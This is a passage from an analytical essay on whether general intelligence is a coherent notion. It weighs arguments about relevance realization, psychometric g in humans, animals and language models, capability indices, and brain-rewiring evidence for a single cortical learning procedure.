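The main example is an engine block, which can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts on one of its corners. Someone who knows only that it holds down paper can't deduce that it will crack a coconut, because a paperweight doesn't need sharp corners.

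Premises 1 and 2 are plausible, but a procedure may still be able to learn to handle cases that nobody can list completely. Nobody can list all the ways people will write the letter *a*, yet machines have sorted handwritten mail for decades. Roli and colleagues could answer that the designers of those machines chose the categories, so the machines discovered nothing new.

A better counterexample is a hide-and-seek experiment that OpenAI published in 2019. Simulated players could move boxes and ramps, and earned rewards only for staying hidden or finding the others. Over hundreds of millions of rounds, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to get in by climbing ramps. Later, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers hadn't known their simulation allowed.

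Roli and colleagues have an answer to cases like this. Discussing Avida, a simulation in which digital organisms evolve and can become predators or parasites, they say that everything these organisms do was implicit in the simulation's setup. But by that standard, cracking coconuts was implicit in the physics of metal and shells before anyone thought of it, so people never discover new uses either. Step 4 can separate machines from people only if "implicit" covers everything machines find but excludes what people find, and the paper gives no definition that does this.

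One could object that programmers wrote the physics of the simulation, while nobody wrote the physics of the real world, so Roli and colleagues also consider a robot with a coconut and an engine block. The robot might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp, but it is unclear how it could tell that this matters and that the block's sliding to the left doesn't. If the solution takes several steps and only the last one shows any sign of success, the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer. With four steps and 100 possible actions at each, blind trial could take 100 million attempts, compared with at most 400 if the robot could recognise each correct step when it made it.

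This is a good explanation of why such problems are hard, but they are hard for animals too. Roli and colleagues mention crows that use tools to solve problems in several steps, and a crow has no time for 100 million attempts. It must have some way of favouring promising steps, perhaps from experience with similar objects. A robot that had cracked nuts with stones could also learn that hard corners break brittle shells, and then try the engine block. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could find this use for the block if it had such a rule, but they assume somebody would have to supply it.

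Premise 3 also blurs the difference between a program's inputs and its concepts. A designer may fix the inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel, without fixing the concepts that the program forms from them. Similarly, the alphabet was fixed long before engines existed, but people use it to write about engine blocks.

Roli and colleagues reply that the designers of a learning program still choose what counts as success. This is true of current methods, but it changes the subject from new uses to goals. Like Bruiger, they hold that only self-maintaining organisms have goals of their own, so nothing matters to an algorithm. But a goal given from outside can also determine what is relevant. If someone tells a robot to open coconuts, the hardness of the block matters and its colour doesn't, whether or not the robot wants anything. Roli and colleagues also allow for powerful AI with "quite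 impressive and general abilities", so they rule out something narrower than general intelligence, if general intelligence is a matter of degree.

### Framing the problem first

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, contrast small worlds such as chess, where every problem is well defined, with the large world in which organisms live. They argue that algorithms work only in small worlds, so something else must first turn a vague problem into a precise one. Their argument restates Dreyfus's regress in terms of search. An algorithm that made the problem precise would need a set of possible features to search through, but choosing that set would be another search problem, which would need a set of its own, and so on.

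Their account of how organisms escape the regress weakens the conclusion. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from toxins. Jaeger and colleagues say it can tell good from bad because of trial and error over countless generations. If so, the regress ends in a habit that natural selection produced, and training by trial and error can produce habits in a program too. A few lines of code can imitate the bacterium's basic method, which is to keep going when the sugar gets more concentrated and to change direction sooner when it doesn't. Jaeger and colleagues would call this mimicry because the program isn't trying to stay alive, but that is again an objection about goals.

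They also compare their claim to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that has explicit rules and covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. This would give organisms an advantage over machines only if organisms lacked such gaps, and nobody has shown that people can recognise every mathematical truth.

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) makes a similar claim about "insight problems", which people solve by seeing them in a new way. One example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. They cannot, because every domino covers one black square and one red one, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Roitblat says that no step-by-step procedure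 can solve problems of this kind, although trying every arrangement may settle a particular case.

However, there is a fast general procedure for the domino problem. Each domino pairs a black square with a neighbouring red one, and standard matching algorithms can determine whether a complete set of such pairs exists on a board of any shape. They also detect boards that can't be covered despite having equal numbers of black and red squares, which counting colours would miss. But somebody first had to see the problem as one of pairing squares. That supports Roitblat's point that people do much of the framing for AI systems, but it doesn't show that no procedure could do the framing. He also thinks general intelligence may be achievable with methods nobody has invented yet.

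### Wegner's interactive machines

The computer scientist Peter Wegner argued in *Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms* (1997) that the standard model of computation is too narrow. A Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of an algorithm, gets all its input at the start and then runs until it gives an answer. An interactive machine receives more input as it runs, and this input may depend on what the machine has already done. Wegner and his colleagues later gave the example of driving home from work, where nobody can supply the whole journey's traffic as input before the car sets off.

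Critics, including Prasse and Rittgen in 1998 and Cockshott and Michaelson in 2007, replied to Wegner that interaction doesn't make programs more powerful than Turing machines. At any moment, an interactive program has received only a finite amount of input, so a Turing machine given the whole history so far can compute the program's next output. The driver, like the agents in Legg and Hutter's measure, may be following a computable policy.

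In one sense, a program and its surroundings can together do more than a Turing machine can. If a program prints the results of truly random coin flips forever, it will almost certainly produce a sequence that no program could generate by itself. But this is due to the coin flips, which don't make the program any better at judging relevance.

### What follows if brains are computable

Another reply applies to all these arguments. Suppose engineers could simulate a person's brain accurately enough on a computer and connect the simulation to a suitable body. The simulation would then find new uses for engine blocks about as often as the person does. Claim (a), that some program describes the agent, would be true of people, and an algorithm could do whatever people do when they judge relevance.

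This reply assumes the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a computer with enough time and memory could simulate any physical process. Nobody has proved it. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that an ordinary wave equation can lead from a computable starting state to an uncomputable later one, although their starting state was highly contrived. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that brains use uncomputable physics. Jaeger and colleagues also reject the thesis and offer living organisms as a counterexample.

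The reply also holds only if an approximation is good enough. Voltages in the brain vary continuously, and a digital computer has to round them off. But heat and other noise disturb these voltages anyway, so very fine rounding probably wouldn't make the simulated brain less capable, though it might change which ideas occur to it at a given time.

Jaeger and colleagues rightly object that a process isn't a computation just because we can simulate it, but (a) requires only a program that matches the agent's behaviour. They accept that simulations can approximate organisms, and insist only that something will always be missing. They also say that their account is compatible with the known laws of physics. Computers seem able to approximate these laws, apart from contrived cases, so it is hard to see what observable ability a good enough simulation would lack, and Jaeger and colleagues don't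 identify one.

Even if the reply succeeds, it establishes only (a), and leaves (b) and (c) open.

### Tests of language models

*EscapeBench*, a 2025 study, bears on how well programs judge relevance. Cheng Qian and colleagues had language models play text-based escape games, in which the player must work out hidden goals and use objects in unusual ways. Without hints, the models got through only 15% of a game on average. When the researchers added software that prompted the models to keep track of unsolved tasks and consider new uses for their tools, the models needed up to 40% fewer steps and hints. This improvement is some evidence that procedures can help with finding new uses.

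*SimpleBench* consists of everyday questions with misleading details. One question asks how many whole ice cubes are left in a frying pan a few minutes after someone adds them while an egg is cooking. The numbers make this look like an arithmetic problem, but the relevant fact is that ice melts. The best model scored about 42% when the test came out in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 76% in late 2025. Nine people averaged about 84%, but that is a very small sample for a human standard. Both model scores predate the newest models, so neither shows what AI can do now.

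High scores wouldn't show how a model reached its answers. Roitblat points out that a system can pass a test by a method that works only for that test. A model might have seen similar puzzles in training, and a written puzzle usually mentions the objects that matter, whereas a real workshop contains thousands that don't. People also chose the task in both tests, so neither measures whether a model can decide what is worth doing, an ability Roli and colleagues consider essential to general intelligence.

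## What correlated abilities show about general intelligence

Psychologists have collected evidence for more than a century on claim (d), that ability is a single quantity. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. According to *A General Dimension of Genetic Sharing Across Diverse Cognitive Traits*, he proposed that one general dimension, *g*, underlies all the results, and that most of the remaining variation in each test is specific to that test.

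### From a table of correlations to a general factor

A correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rise in perfect step, and 0 if there is no such tendency. Suppose a large group of people take four tests, with these (invented) correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Block puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
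| Block puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Each test has a "loading", which is its correlation with the general factor. If the factor is the only thing that two tests share, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. That is enough to work the loadings out:

1. Multiply vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and block puzzles, and divide by the correlation between those two. This gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, the square of vocabulary's loading, so the loading is 0.8.
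2. Divide vocabulary's other correlations by 0.8. The loadings are 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for block puzzles and 0.5 for digit memory.
3. Check the correlations not yet used. Arithmetic and digit memory should correlate at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and block puzzles and digit memory at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Both match the table.

Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance (the spread in people's scores) that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, which average about 44%.

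Many studies of AI use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total that captures as much of the spread in scores as possible. That total also captures some variation specific to each test, so this method gives higher percentages, and the two methods' figures are not directly comparable. For this same table, the first component accounts for about 57% of the spread.

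Real human data resemble the invented table. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor's (*g*'s) share of the variance at 40 to 50%. This factor also doesn't depend much on who designs the tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites research in which general factors from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95. He adds that *g* strongly predicts education, job performance and health. The general factor in humans is therefore a solid finding, although it leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

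### A general factor without a general ability

Krakauer distinguishes *psychometric g*, a statistical regularity, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that would cause that regularity. Psychometric g is a summary, like a share index, which rises when most shares rise but doesn't make them rise.

Dice show how the first kind of *g* can exist without the second. Suppose everyone rolls a red, a blue and a green die once and keeps the results for life. A person's score on the first test is red plus blue, on the second blue plus green, and on the third red plus green. Any two tests share one of their two dice, so their scores correlate at 0.5. The square of each loading is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5, so the general factor accounts for 50% of the variance, about as much as in people. But the dice are independent, and no die counts towards all three tests.

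The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this kind of argument in 1916. In his sampling model, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on some of them. Suppose there are 100 elements, and vocabulary uses 64 of them at random, arithmetic 49, block puzzles 36 and digit memory 25. On average, vocabulary and arithmetic share 64 × 49 ÷ 100, or about 31 elements. Their correlation is that number divided by the square root of 64 × 49, or 0.56. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the rest of the table above.

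We therefore can't tell from correlations whether people differ in one general ability or in many small ones, but we might be able to tell from interventions. If you re-roll only the red die, the first and third scores change and the second stays the same. If every score depended on a single capacity, changing that capacity would change them all.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, mutualism. In their model, abilities start out unrelated, but each helps the others grow. Reading makes it easier to follow a maths textbook, and practice at maths may help with a difficult argument in prose. In a simple version with two abilities, a person's final level in each is her limit for that ability plus a quarter of her final level in the other. Someone with limits of 90 for reading and 60 for maths ends up at 112 and 88, since 90 + 88/4 = 112 and 60 + 112/4 = 88.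 If the two limits vary equally across people and are uncorrelated, the final levels will still correlate at about 0.47, which is typical of human tests.

None of this shows that psychological *g* doesn't exist. Sampling, mutualism and a real general capacity could all be at work together. But we would expect a general factor in each case, so finding one doesn't tell us which explanation is right.

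### Fish and honeybees

Researchers have also reported general factors in mice, dogs, deer and orangutans. Peñaherrera-Aguirre (2024) describes one in cleaner fish that accounts for 19% of the variance across four tasks. *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* reanalyses an experiment on learning in bees and finds factors that account for 47% of the variance when the cues were visual and 52% when they were smells.

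These studies use few tasks, and with only three tests, the fit of a one-factor model can't be tested, as in the first step of the worked example. An animal that is ill or frightened may also do badly on every task.

By these figures, the general factor in bees is about as strong as it is in humans, even though bees can't learn as wide a range of things. The strength of the factor measures how far the differences among individuals in one group fall along a single line, so it can't be used to judge how much any of them can do.

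### The general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac treated 591 language models like human test-takers and correlated their scores on 12 tests, on subjects from algebra to US history. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, well above the figure for humans.

Four of their tests give a quick check on whether one factor is enough. If it is, then splitting four tests into two pairs and multiplying the two correlations should give the same product however you split them. In the invented table it does: 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. For the language models the products are:

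- school word problems with mathematical knowledge, and European history with ethics: 0.80 × 0.94 = 0.75
- word problems with history, and mathematical knowledge with ethics: 0.68 × 0.84 = 0.57
- word problems with ethics, and mathematical knowledge with history: 0.73 × 0.80 = 0.58

The first product is too high to come from the general factor alone, so the two maths tests, history and ethics, or both pairs must share something else. Ilić and Gignac found a second, weaker factor for knowledge and reading. They had predicted four such factors, and settled on a model with one only after their planned model failed.

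Part of the gap between models and people comes from the tests. Exams for language models often have hundreds of questions, which reduces the effect of luck and so raises the correlations between tests. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The set also had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger factor. Ilić and Gignac chose the name "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure the factor was intelligence. It might be achievement, as when one pupil has read more than another.

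Later studies also find a large first factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks, which are standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed a leaderboard from July 2026. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance across 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting for how long it reasons.

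The number of smaller factors is less clear. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three, and Zhu mentions another that found eight among 60 models. The count depends partly on the researcher's rule for when to stop adding factors.

A more serious problem is that newer models are better at nearly everything. If you tested children aged 5 to 15 together, vocabulary would correlate with arithmetic, and both would correlate with shoe size, because all three increase with age. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variance in the first factor. When he removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is very rough, and the data are compatible with no fall at all.

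Language models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, much as human test-takers share schools and textbooks. But developers also redesign models to score higher on the same benchmarks, which doesn't happen with human test-takers.

Zhu also tested how well a single number predicts scores it wasn't fitted to. He held out each of four benchmarks modelled on paid work and predicted it from the other eleven. A simple average explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores, and three factors explained 81%. With another family of prediction methods, which did worse overall, the average predicted better than the three factors. So a single number predicts the results of today's models on today's tests about as well as three factors do.

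### Krakauer's rise and fall of G

Krakauer asked whether the factor changes over time. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 19 had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. After he removed the trend over time from each benchmark, it still accounted for 77%, so the improvement of models over the years explains some of the factor but far from all of it.

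He then dropped the science benchmark and analysed each period separately:

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, all abilities rose together in 2023 because every laboratory used the same method, training a bigger network on more text. The laboratories' methods then diverged. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, arrived in the last period.

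This may be right, but the last row is very weak evidence for it. With only four models, chance correlations are large. Four models with random scores on four benchmarks would typically give a first component of around 60%, so 64% is about what we would expect if there were no structure. Krakauer says he can't confirm a second factor with so few models. The fall from 92% to 80% is stronger evidence, though seven or eight models is still a small group. When he added models one at a time and kept the earlier ones in, the first component never fell below 90%.

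Another, more mundane explanation for the decline is that once the best models all score above 90% on a benchmark, the small differences that remain are largely due to luck, which doesn't correlate across tests. Krakauer notes that such benchmarks become useless for this kind of analysis, and several of his were close to that point by the end.

Krakauer reports that ability in one area now comes at the expense of another, because most correlations turn negative once he subtracts the first component. I don't think the negative correlations show this. His first component is close to a plain average of the five benchmarks. After you subtract a model's average from its scores, the five remainders must sum to roughly zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by lower ones on the others. This alone would make the average correlation about −0.25 even if no ability came at the expense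 of another, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24. The few pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition maths correlates with graduate science, and school maths correlates with programming, which suggests some real specialisation in addition to the general factor.

A weaker general factor wouldn't mean that models are less capable, either. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) found that the general factor in human test results weakened between 2005 and 2024, while scores rose in every domain the study covered.

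### A single scale in daily use

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranks AI models on a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. The index gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, rising as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. On a typical curve, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty would score 88%, a model level with it 50%, and a model two units below it 12%.

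This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new one only on a hard benchmark, models from the years between that were tested on both can link their scores.

The method works only if benchmarks rank models in much the same order, and they mostly do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that comparing models released far apart in time raises such correlations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found a second component, of borderline significance, that is higher in models that are good at multi-step tasks but poor at vision and maths.

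The order of the models on this scale means more than the distances between them. The scale is set by assigning one model a score of 130 and another 150, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ. A rise from 130 to 140 is therefore not necessarily the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150.

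Putting people on the same scale as AI models is harder. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries this and notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI models. No single difficulty rating can be right for such a benchmark, because it would have to be below the humans' ability and above the models'. The post therefore tests a version with four axes. So one scale can work well for similar systems and fail when a different kind of agent is added, as we would expect from the middle form of the contextual claim.

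### Strength and the problem of weights

In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compares intelligence with physical strength. We can say that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother without believing in an essence of strength, because he could beat her at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights. But there may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might box better and the other lift more. Likewise, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no fact about whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

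Alexander puts the correlation between the verbal and maths sections of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, at 0.72, and the correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands at 0.76. He concludes that "intelligence" is a useful word in the same way as "strength". The SAT figure looks more impressive because both hands are doing the same task. But both SAT sections are written exams that schools prepare people for, and verbal skill might correlate much less with cooking or finding one's way through a forest.

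In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue against any single scale of intelligence. To build one, you would have to divide all cognitive work into types of task, decide how much each type counts, and choose a formula for combining the results. Different but equally reasonable choices could produce a very different ranking. They ask, for example, whether to include vision. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, but it isn't obvious that it belongs on the same scale as verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what brains do.

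*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows how much an AGI score can depend on the formula used. Other researchers had scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten areas of ability and taken the plain average, which came to 27% and 58%. Fourati argues that a mind with no long-term memory can't make up for it by knowing more facts, so he used a formula that penalises uneven results. The same scores then gave 7% and 24%, so GPT-5 was still ahead but no longer looked more than halfway to AGI.

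The order stayed the same in that case, but a different way of averaging can reverse it. If one system scores 90 and 10 in two areas and another scores 45 in both, the first has the higher plain average, 50 to 45. But if you multiply each system's two scores and take the square root, the second is ahead, 45 to 30.

The more strongly abilities correlate, the less often the weights matter. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 means that two students picked at random will be in the same order on both SAT sections about 76% of the time. Every weighting of the two sections then gives the same student the higher total, so the weights can change who comes out ahead only in the other 24% of pairs. For a correlation of 0.48, which is typical of human tests, the figures are about 66% and 34%. With ten abilities, one person will seldom be ahead on all of them, though most reasonable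 weightings may still agree on who ranks higher.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single scale loses more information when the correlations between abilities are weaker. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner for the claim that human abilities correlate poorly, which is an overstatement for the abilities that mental tests cover. Their argument is stronger when they compare humans with bats or chess programs, where nobody has shown that the human pattern of correlations applies. Alexander could accept this, because his view needs only that some comparisons come out the same on any sensible weighting, and he grants that others don't.

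One could also try to measure generality without assuming an underlying trait. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose evaluating AI systems by generality, which they first define as average performance across an environment of tasks. They point out that an engineer could build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo without assuming that athletic intelligence exists. They are right, and breadth can likewise be assessed without believing in psychological *g*. But someone must still decide how often each task comes up, so the problem of choosing weights remains.

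The evidence therefore supports a modest version of (d). Among similar agents, on the kinds of task that tests cover, one number gives a lot of information about who will do better. The evidence doesn't support a ranking of all possible agents.

### From correlations to a learning procedure

The main reason not to treat the general factor as a trace of the single learning procedure in claim (b) is that factor analysis detects only differences between people. If everyone had the same learning procedure and differed only in upbringing, the procedure would contribute nothing to any correlation, however important it was. A missing general factor wouldn't refute (b) either. The two machines from the beginning run the same procedure, but because one trains on chess and the other on French, the two skills would be negatively correlated.

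A cause that affects many abilities also needn't be a procedure, as with the calculator's chip speed. Alexander lists education, childhood nutrition, exposure to lead and skill at taking tests among the reasons human abilities correlate.

Still, the correlations give (b) some weak support. If the mind consisted of wholly separate abilities, with separate causes and no influence on one another, we would expect correlations near zero, but they are positive. A single learning procedure that works better in some people than in others would explain this, but so would Thomson's overlapping elements, mutualism, or ordinary differences in health and schooling.

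Most of these tests also measure what someone can do on the day, while (b) is about how they acquired that ability. A more direct study would teach people several new, unrelated subjects under the same conditions and see whether those who learned one fastest also learned the others fastest. Even then, fast learners might owe their speed to better sleep or to study habits they had learned earlier.

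## Where human versatility comes from

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's sense of being general is an illusion. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

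LeCun had said much the same before. In a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and AGI a misnomer. He also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, which argues that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

On the podcast, LeCun said people are bad at chess because they don't have the memory to work through a tree of possible moves. With 30 legal moves in a typical position, the next four moves could go in 30⁴, or 810,000, ways. A computer can check them all quickly, but a person can check only a few. This is a good explanation, but a shortage of memory would limit a player whatever learning procedure she used, so chess is poor evidence that human *learning* is specialised. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that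 evolved for hunting and gathering.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make a similar case in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles deep in the sea. Humans have flown faster and gone deeper in machines they designed, although their distant ancestors rarely built anything harder to make than a spear. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human intelligence isn't universal, and say that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. They suggest judging generality by how much something can learn, rather than how much it knows.

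One could object that no single person could build a submarine from scratch. The comparison is between one whale and a civilisation of engineers, miners and teachers. It shows that the human *species* has an extremely wide range, but not how much of that range comes from the brain and how much from what people teach each other.

### What the two sides disagree about

Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, so his dispute with LeCun is partly about whether to call the wide range of things people can learn "general".

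Hassabis based his claim that a brain could learn anything computable on the idea that brains are approximate Turing machines. But a machine that can run any program can't necessarily find the right one. A home computer from the 1980s would also be a Turing machine if it had unlimited memory, and it learns nothing until someone programs it to.

There is also a factual disagreement. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt extremely well, but "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Part of their evidence is Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is hard for computers and chess is easy, while the reverse is true for people. Their explanation is that evolution prepared people for walking but not for chess. But if that is right, people play chess without machinery that evolved for it, so something in them works outside the range of tasks it evolved for.

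Their other example is echolocation, which many animals do far better than people. Yet some blind people learn to get around obstacles by sound, as the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer mention in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), a paper on brain plasticity. These people are much worse at it than bats, but evolution didn't prepare them to do it. What makes this sort of learning possible is a factual question, and the answer might be a single learning procedure in the brain, a stock of inherited faculties that people put to new uses, or culture.

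### One procedure across the cortex

The cortex is the folded sheet of tissue that covers most of the human brain. Different areas of it deal with sight, hearing, touch, movement and language. In a 1978 essay, the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that the sheet has much the same structure everywhere, with layers of cells arranged in narrow vertical columns. He proposed that every area carries out the same basic operation on whatever input it receives. On this hypothesis, the visual cortex deals with sight because its input comes from the eyes. If that operation includes learning, the cortex would roughly fit claim (b), that one learning procedure acquires all of an agent's skills.

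Similar anatomy is weak evidence for this, because two computer chips can look alike and do different jobs. The cortex also isn't perfectly uniform. In primates, the main visual area is far more densely packed with cells than most other areas. A better test is to send one area's input to another, as Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT did with ferrets.

Ferrets are born with very immature brains. In newborn ferrets, the researchers cut off the usual input to the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus. The researchers left its connections to the cortex intact, so signals from the eyes now reached the auditory cortex by the route sound normally takes.

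Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, showed striped patterns at different angles to four of these animals and recorded the activity of the auditory cortex. In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to stripes at a particular angle. Cells that prefer the same angle sit together in patches, and patches for different angles meet at points, like the vanes of a pinwheel. The rewired auditory cortex came to resemble this in several ways:

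- Its cells were as sharply tuned to particular angles as cells in a normal visual cortex.
- It had patches and pinwheels, but only 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in the visual cortex. The patches were also larger and less regular.
- When the researchers injected a tracer to find long-range connections, it marked about 12 separate clusters of cells. The number was also about 12 in the visual cortex, but only 4 in a normal auditory cortex.

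The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets didn't respond to the patterns at all. So the input strongly affected how the cortex wired itself, but it didn't produce a normal visual cortex. The relay station also changed only partly. According to *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*, fibres from the two eyes separated there as they would in the visual relay, but the cells kept their usual auditory layout.

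Another experiment, described in Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), tested whether the animals responded to these signals as light or as sound. The researchers rewired only one half of each ferret's brain, then trained the animals to go left when the normal half detected a light and right when they heard a sound. Next, they showed a light that only the rewired half could detect. If the signal had seemed like a sound, the ferrets should have gone right, but they went left. Makin and Krakauer recount that destroying the rewired auditory cortex largely eliminated the response to light, while destroying the remaining visual relay made little difference.

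The ferrets' behaviour shows only that their brains grouped the light with other lights rather than with sounds, though Mind Hacks concludes that they experienced it as visual. Their sight through the rewired half was also poorer than normal, since they needed coarser stripes to tell patterns apart. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, republished by LibreTexts, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen calls the results astonishing but cautions that the tests covered only crude aspects of vision. He treats the findings as limited support for common principles of learning.

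Rewiring may also have somewhat impaired the ferrets' hearing. The title of a later paper (Mao and Pallas, 2012) describes a "compromise" of auditory tuning after visual inputs invade the auditory cortex. A brain area that can learn two jobs may therefore do each less well when it has to do both.

Makin and Krakauer think people have read too much into the ferret experiments. Detecting a light doesn't require cells tuned to angles, so the behaviour doesn't show that the animals used their new pinwheels. They also point out that the auditory and visual areas had a similar layout to begin with, so the auditory cortex may have applied its ordinary operation to a new input. Experiments on hamsters partly address the point about tuning, because after similar surgery, hamsters without the normal visual pathway could still learn to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones.

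The point about layout supports Mountcastle. If the auditory cortex can handle vision because it does the same thing as the visual cortex, his hypothesis is right at least for the areas that first receive information from the senses. Makin and Krakauer disagree with him mainly about whether it holds for the rest of the cortex. They deny that every piece of cortex can take on any job, and say that nobody knows what would happen if researchers sent visual input to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which has a different structure.

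Learning also depends on structures outside the cortical sheet. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, even though he never remembered having practised. People therefore have at least two learning mechanisms that can fail separately. This rules out a very literal version of (b), but not a version in which the learning procedure has several parts. Remembering events is useful in cooking, chess and French alike, so the hippocampus is more like the heart in Yudkowsky's comparison than like DENDRAL's rules for amines.

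### Inherited faculties

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky held nearly the opposite view from Mountcastle's. He thought intelligence comes from a "vast diversity" of simple processes, with no single principle behind them. Nielsen gives two kinds of evidence for such views. One is human universals, such as music, dance, swear words, verbs and a taboo on mother-son incest. The other is that particular functions tend to occupy similar places in everyone's brain.

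Neither argument is conclusive. Every known society uses fire, but this is no reason to think that people inherit a faculty for lighting it. Reading is a counterexample to the argument from location. Literate adults mostly recognise written words with the same small area on the left side of the brain, although writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people's ancestors couldn't read until recently. A shared location can therefore result from similar connections and experience. Nielsen argues more generally that different brain areas might arise from shared principles, much as gravity explains the motion of both planets and comets.

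Brain injuries around the time of birth provide better evidence. If any area of cortex could learn any job, babies should recover well from strokes, because healthy tissue would take over. Makin and Krakauer report that recovery is often poor, and that most of these children have lifelong disabilities. Language is a partial exception. Some children who lose the usual language areas on the left go on to speak normally, using the matching areas on the right. But the right side takes some part in language in healthy people too, so language has moved to the tissue that was already most suitable. The evidence from strokes is limited because they often destroy the wiring beneath the cortex as well, and an area that no longer receives the right signals can't learn from them, however flexible it is.

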